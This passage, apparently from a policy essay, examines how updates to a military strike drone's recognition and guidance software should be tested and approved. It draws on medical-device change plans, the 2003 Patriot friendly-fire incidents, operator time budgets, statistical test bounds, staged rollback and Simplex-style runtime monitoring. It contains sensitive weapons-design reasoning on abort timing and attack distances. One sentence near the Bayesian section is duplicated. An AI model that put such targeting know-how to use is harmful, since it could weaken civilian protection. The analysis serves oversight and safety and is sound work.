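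In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe a real update under such a plan. Some of them work for the manufacturer of the software, Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease from CT scans. The new version also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. They ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The versions agreed on 96.7 per cent of them and, judging by the published figures, the new one corrected eight cases and got two newly wrong. It detected the disease in 44.6 per cent of the patients who had it, up from 41.0 per cent. The statistical test ruled out a loss of 10 percentage points, the margin set in the plan. The manufacturer kept the old version for patients whose additional data are missing.

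Such plans are still uncommon. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had one.

A plan for the drone could allow engineers to retrain the classifier on new desert images of the same target classes, taken with the same camera. The new version would have to produce no more wrong matches than the approved one and none on ambulances or buses, and operators would have to catch its mistakes as reliably as before. The plan would not cover using the drone in a town, adding a new class of target or automating final guidance.

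The precedent is weaker where an enemy is involved. The same 300 patients can remain a fair test for years because a lung disease does not change its appearance to fool a scanner. An enemy who disguises trucks as civilian vehicles can make the drone's test images obsolete in weeks, and an update could then pass every agreed test and fail in the field. If engineers retrain the model on images from the front, the enemy can also influence what the model learns by staging what the drone sees. Finally, a plan can list only changes that someone foresaw, but the most urgent changes may be responses to tricks that nobody expected.

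An adaptive enemy is also the best reason to have a plan. Porter and colleagues want testers to compare how quickly an adversary can find a way to exploit a system with how quickly its owners can respond. Suppose the enemy needs 21 days to find a disguise that fools each new version of the drone's classifier. If retraining and full approval take 56 days, the drone works properly for 21 of every 77 days, or 27 per cent of the time. If an agreed plan cuts the response to 10 days, the drone works properly for 21 of every 31 days, or 68 per cent of the time.

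The idea therefore carries over if officials approve a procedure and its boundaries but let the test change. The plan could require that some test images be recent and that a separate team try to fool each new version, and it could expire after a few months. Because of the variant clause of Directive 3000.09, an American plan would also have to specify which enemy countermeasures it covers. Someone outside the programme should check the results, since a ministry that wants the drone back in action is less independent of the programme than the FDA is of a manufacturer.

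### Small changes that add up

Several changes can each pass review and together produce a system that nobody would have approved. Suppose trials show that the drone's operators need 45 seconds to catch a wrong proposal reliably, and the design gives them 60. One update sharpens the picture but delays it by 4 seconds. Another adds a confirmation screen that takes 6 seconds. A third makes proposals expire 10 seconds earlier, because vehicles have begun to move faster. Any one of these would leave at least 50 seconds, so each reviewer would be right to approve it on its own. Together they leave 40, so the claim that operators can reliably catch wrong proposals no longer holds.

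Accuracy can decline in the same way. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls a gradual deterioration over successive approved updates "bio-creep". In simulations, it occurred regularly under approval policies that did not control the rate of wrong approvals. Policies that controlled this rate limited the deterioration and still approved most of the good updates.

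Comparing each new version with the last fully tested one, as well as with its immediate predecessor, helps testers catch losses that build up over several updates. Fibresolve's detection rate could fall from 41 to 21 per cent over four updates if each lost 5 percentage points and only had to stay within 10 points of the version before it. Measured against the original, the second update would already reach the 10-point limit. The FDA asks manufacturers to compare changes with the unmodified device and to consider their cumulative impact.

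The comparison should cover people as well as software. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7 Equipment design manufacture and maintenance* (2024) tells those assessing risk to consider the combined effect of shortfalls in maintenance, training and crewing, and to limit operations where necessary until the shortfalls are fixed. For the drone, the record of the last full test should therefore include how many aircraft each operator watched and how experienced the operators were. A unit that has since gone from one drone per operator to four is working under very different conditions from those tested, even if it has never installed a software update.

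Incident reports are unlikely to reveal gradual degradation. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on medical AI, points out that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture it, because no single step counts as a reportable event. A programme office can instead keep a running total of the differences from the last fully tested version, and order a new full test when the total reaches a limit or after a set number of updates.

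Testers need to run both the old and new versions under present conditions. An old score from open desert against an undisguised enemy would make almost any later version look worse, and might lead a unit to roll back to software that the enemy already knows how to fool.

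## Redesigning the human role

Automated final guidance would help the surveillance-and-strike drone resist jamming, but it would also take away the operator's last chance to abort. This would happen without anyone intending to change the operator's job. The abort button would still be on the screen, and the manual might still include instructions for using it. The team therefore has to redesign the human role along with the software.

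### Who does what

Engineers call the division of work between people and machines function allocation. Boardman and McNeish want teams to review it regularly and base it on methods such as task analysis, a step-by-step study of what people have to do. The table shows the drone's allocation before the change, after engineers add only the guidance software, and after a redesign of the whole task.

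| Function | Before | Software changed alone | Whole task redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the target | Operator | Operator | Operator, who confirms again before the link fails |
| Keep to the approved vehicle | Software, with the operator watching | Software | Software, which breaks off if it loses the vehicle |
| Notice people arriving nearby | Operator | Nobody | Operator until the link fails; planners reduce the risk afterwards by excluding busy places |
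| Stop the attack | Operator | Nobody | Operator until the link fails, then software under limits set by planners |

Where the table has "Nobody", neither the operator nor the software now performs the function, because it depended on a link that the designers expect to lose. A description of the new software would not reveal this, so the team has to list everything the operator used to do, including things no requirement mentioned, such as noticing a child beside the truck.

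John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has studied the same problem in the Patriot air defence system. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he uses the term "undisciplined automation" for automating functions without regard to the effect on human performance. Operators then have to deal with whatever the machine cannot handle. He found that the Patriot's designers paid little explicit attention to what those leftover tasks were or whether people could perform them.

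### A time budget for the final check

A time budget compares how long a person needs for a task with how long the system allows. All the figures here are illustrative and concern the operator's final check during the drone's approach, which is separate from the minute allowed for judging the original proposal.

In the old version, the camera gives a clear view of the ground around the target from 20 seconds before impact. An operator needs 14 seconds to understand the picture, decide, and send an abort command that takes effect, which leaves 6 seconds to spare. The new version is built for places where jamming cuts the link 30 seconds before impact, so the clear view would come 10 seconds after the operator has lost contact.

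| | Old version | New version, same procedure | New version, earlier check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final check starts | 20 s before impact | 20 s before impact | 50 s before impact |
| Link fails | Not before impact | 30 s before impact | 30 s before impact |
| Time available | 20 s | None | 20 s |
| Time needed | 14 s | 14 s | 14 s |
| Time to spare | 6 s | None | 6 s |

The operator must start the check at least 44 seconds before impact (30 + 14), or 50 seconds to keep the old margin.

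Moving the check earlier restores the operator's time to decide, but the operator decides with less information. The period in which the operator cannot respond to events has grown from the last 14 seconds to the last 44. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 20 metres in 14 seconds and 62 metres in 44. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 190 metres in 14 seconds and 610 metres in 44.

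The picture is also worse earlier in the approach. If the drone flies at a steady speed, it is two and a half times as far away 50 seconds before arrival as it is 20 seconds before, so a person appears only 40 per cent as tall on the screen. Operators may well need more than 14 seconds to interpret the smaller image, so testers would have to measure the time again.

Jammers will not all cut the link at the same moment. If the link fails 40 seconds before impact, an operator who starts 50 seconds before impact has only 10 seconds to send confirmation. Designers should plan for the earliest loss they can reasonably expect, and the drone should break off if it has received no confirmation by then. In Trabucco's fictional Reaper case, by contrast, the drone fired because nobody had answered.

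An operator needs 28 seconds to check two drones one after the other. If both drones start their approaches together, the 20-second window is too short, so the software must stagger the approaches or the unit must assign a second operator.

### Limits that replace live supervision

For the last 44 seconds, the people near the target depend on limits that planners set beforehand. Boardman and McNeish mention limits on place and time, pre-programmed responses to specific situations, and criteria for aborting.

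The limit on where the system can attack has to reflect how far people can travel after the operator's last useful look. If cars drive through the area at 50 kilometres per hour, planners would have to keep attacks about 610 metres from any open road, where 190 metres might have been enough before. This would rule out attacks in most towns. Planners could use a shorter distance where troops have closed the road, but they would need to know that it was still closed.

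The confirmation should expire if the attack takes longer than planned. Otherwise the drone could circle for several minutes and then attack based on an old picture. The drone should attack only the confirmed vehicle, and break off if it loses sight of that vehicle or cannot distinguish it from another. It should then go to a place that planners chose before the flight, without looking for a new target.

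Engineers might propose software that detects people near the target and aborts by itself. This could save lives, but it would add a recognition function with its own errors. Planners should not shorten the safe distance because of it until testers have shown how often it misses someone.

In some places, no set of limits will both protect civilians and leave the drone useful. The commander should forbid automated final guidance in those places and accept that jamming will defeat some attacks.

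### Filling in the HFM-330 requirements

HFM-330's example requirements apply to "appropriately trained" people and contain bracketed terms for each project to define. The table gives illustrative values for the drone with automated final guidance.

| Requirement | Bracketed term | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Sufficient freedom | The operator can confirm, refuse or order another pass without asking permission |
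| Ability to influence the system | Sufficient functionality | An abort works until the link fails; without a confirmation, the drone breaks off |
| Time | Sufficient time | 20 seconds for the final check, ending before the earliest expected loss of the link |
| Understanding of the present situation | Sufficiently accurate | Operators notice people near the target in 95 of 100 test scenes, viewed from the new distance |
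| Understanding of the likely situation after supervision ends | Sufficiently accurate | Planners and operators identify 95 of 100 test cases in which someone could reach the target within 44 seconds |
| Understanding of the system | Sufficiently accurate | Operators know in 99 of 100 checks whether an abort can still reach the drone |
| Ability to predict behaviour | Sufficient accuracy | Operators predict in 95 of 100 test cases whether the drone will continue or break off |

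In the group's examples, people must also be able to limit the system's effects by time, place or behaviour, as the drone's planners can. They also need suitable training environments where they can learn how the system behaves and what its limits are.

A project can meet the wording of the time requirement but miss its purpose. If the team copies "20 seconds" from the old specification, the new drone passes because its camera still gives a clear view for 20 seconds, even though the operator cannot do anything during that time. The requirement has to specify when the period begins and ends, as well as its length.

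The requirement about the likely future situation mattered less when the operator could watch until impact. After the change, it may be the hardest to meet, because it requires a forecast about people whom nobody may have seen yet. Operators could score 95 out of 100 on the present situation and still miss people in one scene out of 20.

### Redesigning the screen

The old abort button is now misleading because it looks the same whether or not it can work. A better screen would count down to the expected loss of the link and visibly disable the button once the link fails. It would also show which vehicle the drone has marked and how old the picture is.

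*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a method for finding such problems early. Analysts draw the decisions of the person and the machine as two linked loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They ask what could go wrong wherever information passes between the loops. For example, they ask whether a small change in the machine's input would greatly change its output, whether the machine reports its own uncertainty, and whether people will use the output as the designer intended. They then trace each possible failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

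The paper's example is an imaginary AI tool that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. The example draws on a real incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. If controllers cannot understand a recommendation in time, they may start to ignore the tool, which the paper calls disuse, or they may follow the recommendation anyway, which it calls misuse.

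During the final check, the marker on the drone's screen might jump between two similar trucks. Some operators would then refuse every attack, while others would confirm whichever truck the marker was on. Accident reports would reveal only the second reaction, so it makes sense to monitor operators' acceptance patterns, as Larwood and colleagues suggest. Their method can identify both reactions in advance but cannot predict how common each will be, because they tried it on an invented system with no participants.

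The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) offers broader advice, which a Danish-led research team compiled with 49 specialists from different disciplines and regions. It recommends involving users in designing and testing the interface, showing them when the system is not performing as expected, and giving them several courses of action instead of nudging them towards one. It also cautions against overloading users, so the drone's designers cannot simply add a warning for every possible failure.

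Experienced operators also have trouble with redesigned screens because they already have habits. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends keeping designs consistent, especially for systems that are likely to be upgraded, and clearly explaining to existing users any departure from what they know. Habit makes a control that looks the same but has a new effect particularly dangerous. This happened in 2003, when a change of procedure gave an ordinary Patriot control a new effect without changing how it looked.

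### The Patriot before the 2003 war

The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A high risk of error was acceptable there, but the Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where many friendly aircraft might be flying.

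Early studies in which Hawley took part found the Patriot's automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, because its rules did not work well in ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use that mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. After the war, the Army was convinced that the Patriot had been a success and began to rely on the automatic mode.

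Hawley warned of the consequences in a 1992 paper, but he could not persuade the developers of the Patriot system and its training. After the war, the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley later described a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. Instructors drilled crews in routines, and personnel practices tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Tests had already shown that the Patriot could misclassify what its radar detected, but training did not include this information.

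### Three incidents in eleven days

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, examined the Patriot's performance in the invasion of Iraq. The United States had up to 40 fire units, and its allies had 22. They were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the task force judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile the Patriots engaged.

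On 23 March 2003, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The crew had less than 10 seconds to decide, according to Hawley, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. The Patriot destroyed the aircraft and killed both people on board. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) records that a Patriot radar illuminated an American F-16 two days later. The pilot mistook the radar for part of an enemy missile system and fired at it, but nobody was hurt.

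After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before the system could fire. They had units put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready status. This redesigned the human role in the field through procedure alone. It gave people back a decision, but through a control normally used to prepare equipment.

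On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for an engagement. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries below him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker instead found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died.

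The new safeguard had worked as intended until the person in charge released it without realising that this was a decision to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted. His objection is convincing, because under the procedure the order to get ready was also the order to fire.

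The two investigations emphasise different causes. The task force put poor identification of friendly aircraft first. Coalition aircraft carried equipment that should have identified them electronically as friendly, but it performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries also received too little information from other air defence systems. Hawley's team concentrated on uncritical trust in the system and poor training. Better training might have taught the crew that fired on the Tornado to doubt the system's classification, though it could not have supplied the data the system lacked. The task force cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

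Both investigations recommended more human control over engagements. The task force also wanted safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing similarly urged units to use "procedural methods" of identification. Corridors are a form of prior control that lets crews rely on where an aircraft is flying when they have only seconds to identify it.

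### What the later changes achieved

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, made the first change after the F/A-18 incident by withdrawing the units' authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to obtain permission. In practice, the restriction took the Patriots out of action. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for them to engage.

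The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, described in another article by Hawley, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Like standby, it blocks automatic engagements, but operators must explicitly consent before the system fires at a particular track. Because consent now has its own control, preparing a launcher no longer also orders it to fire.

The Army also tried out a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion command post, because it no longer considered two people in a van enough to run an engagement. Instructors added cases like those of 2003 to the training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks accepting that the system can be wrong was perhaps the most important change. But in 2017 he reported that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and that soldiers still did not stay in these jobs long enough to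 become proficient.

The clearest evidence of the changes' effect comes from an operational test of new software, Post-Deployment Build 6. Soldiers from a Patriot unit trained from autumn 2005 to summer 2006, then ran air battles with the new software and the Fire Coordination Center. They completed the training events but did not reach the performance objectives. Simulated friendly fire, and the conditions that lead to it, were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that using the software required more of operators than the training standard provided. Hawley writes that the request to release the software nevertheless mostly did not address these human problems.

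The test shows that new software and an extra command post did not prevent the old errors when operators lacked the skill to use them. It does not show that the redesign was bad, because the software, the command post and the crew's tasks had all changed at once and the crew was poorly prepared, so nobody could tell how much each factor contributed. Similar errors kept appearing in later tests, especially when events departed from the script.

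### Retraining operators after a change

Hawley's team was mildly surprised that each design change meant to improve oversight also required more training. The changes altered how units used the Patriot, which changed what crews had to know.

The team then tried a different kind of training with participants from an operational Patriot unit, using stand-alone simulators, new lessons and expert soldiers as instructors. The lessons followed deliberate practice, which means working repeatedly on the skills that need improvement. The team reported positive results for both the training's performance and how people received it. However, the article gives no scores or comparison with conventionally trained crews, so it offers only modest support for the method. Units could later buy the equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

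More recent advice is similar but adds no measurements. The AutoPractices Project recommends updating training whenever a system or its interface changes, and retesting the system after updates. It also recommends hands-on practice that includes ambiguous cases and failures, and teaching people when to trust a system's output, since too little trust can be as harmful as too much.

The drone's most experienced operators may need the most retraining. They have learned to wait for the close view before deciding, which was sensible in the old version but is too late in the new one. They need to practise deciding 50 seconds before impact, from a smaller picture, until they can do it under pressure. Instructors should sometimes cut the link early so that operators see that the drone breaks off without them.

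Commanders and planners need retraining as well. The tactical director in 2003 did not operate the launchers, but he needed to know what his order would make them do. A drone commander must know that "confirm" now releases the aircraft to act for 30 seconds, during which nobody can supervise it. Standing orders should use words that describe the effect, and no order to prepare should be able to start an attack.

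If a unit receives the new version gradually, operators may fly the old drone in the morning and the new one in the afternoon. The unit could avoid some confusion by using only one version in each shift. Operators would need retraining after a rollback too, since they would have to relearn when their last chance to abort comes.

More training time cannot solve every problem. Even well-trained operators struggle to stay vigilant through long, uneventful watches, and Hawley warns that simulators cannot easily prepare them for the extreme situations in which they have to intervene. The design has to change if trained operators still need 14 seconds and the drone allows only 10.

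### When there is no time for a person

Some officers think designs like this give human judgement too much weight. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, argues that US policy rests on outdated assumptions about how much time people have. In Montgomery's fictional example, a destroyer is on a peacetime patrol with its air defence system set to require an operator's permission. The crew gets less than five seconds' warning of incoming missiles, and the ship is hit. Patriot operations after April 2003 lend this argument some support, because the permission rule left units unable to do their main job in time.

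Hawley does not oppose automation in such cases, and he accepts that a mass attack by ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who tried to control every engagement. But this argument does not apply well to the surveillance-and-strike drone, because its operator can usually order another pass, while a ship under attack cannot delay the missile. The force may lose a target by breaking off an attack, and sometimes that target will go on to kill friendly troops, but in most attacks the force chooses the moment and can leave time for a person to decide.

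### Control by designers or by commanders

The AutoPractices Project emphasizes the early stages of a system's life, when officials and engineers set its boundaries. It warns that commanders may think they have more influence than earlier decisions have left them. Experience with the Patriot supports this view. Hawley describes its automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement. Commanders who wanted a pause had to improvise one, and it failed within days. Engineers later built the same pause into the system, without the ambiguity of the improvised version.

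The opposing view is that only commanders know the context, and the Patriot is evidence for this too. Its control logic suited heavy missile attacks, but the crews of 2003 were working under thousands of friendly aircraft. Commanders in Iraq could know about this air traffic, which designers in the 1970s could not have foreseen. Hawley advises units to work out for themselves how to use an automated system rather than follow its developers without question.

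Design seems to matter more for whether a choice exists at all. If designers provide no way for the drone to receive an order in its last 30 seconds, none can reach it, however well the commander understands the town. But designers cannot know whether families are using a particular road on a given morning. Engineers should therefore build in the drone's rule for breaking off and an adjustable safe distance, which the commander should set for each mission. Commanders should be able to increase this distance on their own authority, but reducing it below the tested minimum should require new evidence and a new approval, because that would change the design.

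Designers also have to learn from the people who use the system. Hawley writes that most substantive evaluation in US programmes happens when development is nearly complete and there is rarely time or money to redo earlier work. Human-factors specialists can advise designers better once a prototype exists. A fielded drone is more useful than a prototype because it already has operators who know its faults and can try the new division of work before their unit has to depend on it.

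## Testing a changed system quickly in the field

Suppose the enemy starts draping its trucks in new netting, and the surveillance-and-strike drone stops recognising them. The force's change plan, agreed in advance, allows ten days for a response. Engineers spend two days retraining the recognition model on recent images, which leaves eight to find out whether the new version works and whether the retraining has broken anything else. That is too little time to repeat the original test campaign, but testers can start with the tests that take the least time and effort, so that most bad versions fail before anyone has to fly them.

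The US Department of Defense recommends much the same order in its guidebook on testing autonomous systems. Testers begin with large batches of cheap tests on single components, then use the results to choose a few realistic tests of the whole system. Cases that the software will obviously pass or fail add little evidence, so testers should use flights for the cases in between. The department acknowledges that a method can cover a great many situations only by simplifying them, and that the most accurate tests are too slow and expensive to cover more than a few.

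### An eight-day sequence

The times in the table are illustrative. They assume that the recordings, the simulator and the test equipment are ready before the enemy's netting appears.

| Step | What it can show | What it misses | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated regression tests | Whether the new version still gets right what the old one did | Anything for which nobody has written a test | A few hours |
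| Replay of recorded missions | How the new version classifies what the camera really saw | What would have happened if the drone had acted differently | Overnight |
| Simulation | Behaviour in thousands of varied missions, including dangerous ones | Anything the simulator represents wrongly | 1 day |
| Hardware tests | Whether the software runs fast enough on the drone's own computer and works with its sensors | Most of the variety of real missions | 1 day |
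| Trials with operators | Whether people catch the new version's mistakes in time | Rare faults | 2 days |
| Release to one unit | Performance against the real enemy | Rare faults, and conditions in other units' areas | 3 days |
| Monitoring, with rollback if needed | Rare faults and slow changes across the whole force | Mistakes that nobody recognises | Continuous; minutes to hours to restore the old version |

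Testers should already know from the change-impact analysis which regression tests to repeat. The US Department of Defense advises them to include cases where something goes wrong, such as a lost connection or an invalid input, and to check that the software recovers. Engineers can add a test for every fault that units report, so the tests improve the longer the drone is in service.

In a replay, the new version receives old camera footage as if it were live. This works well for testing recognition, because the footage stays the same however the software interprets it, but badly for testing guidance. If the new version would have turned left where the drone turned right, the footage still shows the view from the right turn.

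A simulator responds to the drone's choices and can run faster than real time. The speed matters because the department estimates that there are billions or trillions of possible combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action. But a simulator that predates the new netting may represent it wrongly or not at all, so an update could easily pass this step without showing that it can handle the real netting. When realistic tests contradict the simulation, the department tells testers to look for a flaw in the model, fix it and run the batch again. In an eight-day programme, that could take an unplanned day.

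Hardware tests start on a bench, where testers connect the drone's own computer to a simulated world and check that its decisions arrive in time. Before the few flights that follow, testers can look for dangerous situations on paper. In one method, system-theoretic process analysis, a team maps which people and software give commands to which parts, then asks what happens if a command doesn't come, comes when it shouldn't, comes at the wrong moment, or lasts too long or too short a time. The guidebook describes a team that did this for an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the mandatory airworthiness and safety checks but before the test flights. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. The issues included ambiguous handovers between people and software, and a possibly unsafe manoeuvre for handing control back to a person.

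Testers can also see a system fail without knowing why. If the drone ignores a netted truck, the camera may have missed it, or the software may have misclassified it, or classified it correctly but ranked it too low to propose. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, argues that testers need to see the software's internal decisions to tell these causes apart. Otherwise, engineers with three days left may repair the wrong part.

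The order of the steps can change. Two or three operators should see the new version on the first day, because they may notice at once that they can't use it. Miller describes an experimental scope for US Marines' rifles that addressed real problems but needed batteries, and having to carry spares disqualified it. People who want to field a system early often argue that they can improve it later, but that works only if the first users can use it at all.

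### What 30 clean trials prove

Suppose ten operators each complete three trials with the new version, without live weapons, and none of the thirty trials fails. Each trial runs from the first proposal to the decision to attack, and counts as a failure if the operator and drone together choose a wrong vehicle.

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n* (the rule of three). The exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is slightly lower when *n* is small.

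| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

After 30 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the system's failure rate is below about 9.5 per cent. A version that fails on average once in 20 engagements would still have a 21 per cent chance of passing all 30. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, testers need 299 trials without a failure, about ten times as many as they have managed in two days.

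A single failure raises the requirement to 473 trials in total, with no further failure. Testers have to choose the number of trials beforehand. If they plan 299, see one failure and then extend the test to 473, the drone gets two chances to pass. A version with a failure rate of exactly 1 per cent would then pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers run the 30 trials in three sessions, each on one road in one kind of light, then in the worst case every trial in a session succeeds or fails together. The testers then effectively have only three trials, and the upper bound is 63 per cent. Using more drones doesn't help because, as Sparrow and colleagues point out, machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way.

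They also object, more fundamentally, that a bound of 9.5 per cent applies to the mix of situations that the testers chose. Nobody knows what mix an autonomous system will meet in use, even without an enemy looking for situations in which it fails. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that statistical sampling cannot solve this problem. They want testers to search deliberately for failures and combine the results with other evidence in an assurance argument. There is a precedent in how armed forces approve systems that contain explosive or other energetic materials. The accepted chance of a catastrophe is typically below 1 in a million, which would take about 3 million trials without a catastrophe to show, so analysts rely on other evidence.

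Random trials are worth running because they can expose a common fault quickly. But if testers have two days for operator trials, they should spend some of that time on the hardest cases a separate team can devise.

 Some of the time should go to the hardest cases that a separate team can devise.

### Borrowing evidence from the old version

Testers usually have some evidence from before the change, such as a record of one failure in 500 comparable trials of the old version. They can count part of that record by using Bayesian statistics, which the US Department of Defense recommends for bringing in prior knowledge.

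The calculation starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely before any trial. The posterior mean, which is the average estimate after testing, is (1 + failures) / (2 + trials). With 30 clean trials and nothing borrowed from the old record, the estimate is 1/32, or 3.1 per cent. If testers give the old record a weight of 0.2, its 500 trials count as 100 and its one failure counts as 0.2. The estimate becomes 1.2/132, or 0.9 per cent, and the 95 per cent upper limit falls from 9.2 per cent to about 2.5.

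The improvement comes entirely from the weight, which is a judgement about how similar the two versions are. The table shows how much the results depend on that weight, including when the new version performs badly.

| Weight of the old record | Old trials count as | Estimate after 30 clean trials | Estimate after 3 failures in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.1% | 12.5% |
| 0.05 | 25 | 1.8% | 7.1% |
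| 0.2 | 100 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 500 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

The last column shows the danger that old successes will hide new failures. A version that has just failed three of 30 trials, or 10 per cent, still gets an estimated failure rate of 3.2 per cent when the old record has a weight of 0.2. If the new version were as good as the old one, three failures in 30 would occur about 3 times in 100,000. Testers who see such a result should drop the old record and investigate.

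Borrowing from the old record is unjustified when the update changed whatever produces the failures. For the netting update, even a weight of 0.2 is hard to defend for recognition, because engineers retrained that component and retraining can break what used to work. The old record is still good evidence that the drone obeys an abort command, as long as the part that handles the command hasn't changed. Testers should therefore give each claim its own weight.

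The old record also loses its value if the conditions have changed. Five hundred trials against bare trucks, with one drone per operator, are weak evidence of how the system will perform against netted trucks with four drones per operator. Someone has to set the weight given to the old trials before the new ones begin, preferably someone who doesn't need the update to pass, because it is easy to find a reason for a higher weight once the deadline is close.

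### The cost of frequent updates

The enemy will change its netting again, and the force may update the drone every week. If each update has an independent 5 per cent chance of carrying a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93 per cent, and the force should expect two or three. To keep the yearly chance below 10 per cent, it would have to cut the chance per update to about 1 in 500, and no two-day trial could show that it had done so.

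If a monthly update carries the same 5 per cent risk as a weekly one, switching to monthly updates lowers the chance of at least one problem in a year to 46 per cent. But if engineers simply save up four weeks of changes and release them together, most of the risk remains, and when something goes wrong they have four weeks of changes to check instead of one. Updating less often reduces the risk only if it means making fewer changes or testing each one better.

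A force that updates weekly should therefore assume that a faulty version will get through testing, and plan to limit the damage. With 2.6 faults a year, units would use a faulty version for about 36 days a year if each fault took two weeks to find and remove, and for about five days a year if each took two days.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, one unit gets the new version first, and the others follow if that version works well. Suppose ten units make 10 engagements a day each, and the update has a fault that appears on average once in 50 engagements. The fault will first appear after about half a day on average if all ten units receive the update at once, or about five days if only one does. Either way, the force will make about 50 engagements with the update before the fault appears.

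Testing on one unit instead of ten reduces the number of faults that follow the first. If investigators need two days to confirm the fault and order a rollback, ten units will make 200 more engagements in that time and have about four more faults. One unit will make 20 more engagements, with less than an even chance of another fault.

One unit has only 30 engagements in three days, which gives about a 45 per cent chance of seeing this fault at least once. If three units then use the new version for another three days, the chance rises to about 91 per cent. Widening the release in steps is therefore much safer than going from one unit to all ten. But the units that wait are still flying a drone that can't detect netted trucks. Commanders might reasonably accept a faster release for a system that protects troops from attack.

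Some units should keep the old version during the first stages for comparison. If both versions start missing trucks in the same week, the enemy has probably changed something. If only the new one does, the update is the more likely cause.

Engineers have to test rollback separately, checking that the old version still works with the current maps and radios and that a unit can restore it without their help. A drone whose link is jammed in flight will keep the faulty version until it lands. Rollback is harder for decision-support software that builds up a memory as it works, because restoring an earlier version doesn't remove what the software has stored since, so engineers also need a copy of the memory saved before the fault.

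The behavior of such software can also drift from its test results without an update. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented test practices and compared the assumptions behind them with the properties of AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps and retain what they learn. Because an agent with a memory changes from one week to the next, they want test evidence to have an expiry condition and an owner, which makes fielding the agent a continuing decision. They also find that the record cannot support broad claims about how such systems behave, though narrower claims, such as those about a bounded mission, may be possible as methods mature.

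The drone's recognition model has no memory of this kind, but its approval could expire, for instance after 30 days or when operators reject an unusual share of its proposals. This fits what the US Department of Defense calls post-acceptance testing. The department expects that it will often be impossible to test systems completely before fielding them, partly because many of the worst failures are very rare. It recommends monitoring fielded systems, testing them regularly in realistic scenarios and having separate teams try to make them fail.

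The department also recommends continuous testing, in which one team tests throughout development and service and each result shapes the next test. It acknowledges that contracts may not provide for this, that current policy does not always support it, and that it may be optimistic to hope to combine developers' tests, government tests and operator training. The guidebook gives advice and assigns no responsibilities, so a programme can ignore it.

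### Runtime assurance

Testing before release is meant to find faults, while runtime assurance limits their effects by putting a simpler, trusted component in charge of a complex one. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes as having four parts: a complex controller that normally runs the system, a monitor that watches it, a verified safe controller, and a switch that hands control to the safe controller when the conditions for safe operation no longer hold. This design restricts the complex controller's authority because nobody can fully verify that controller.

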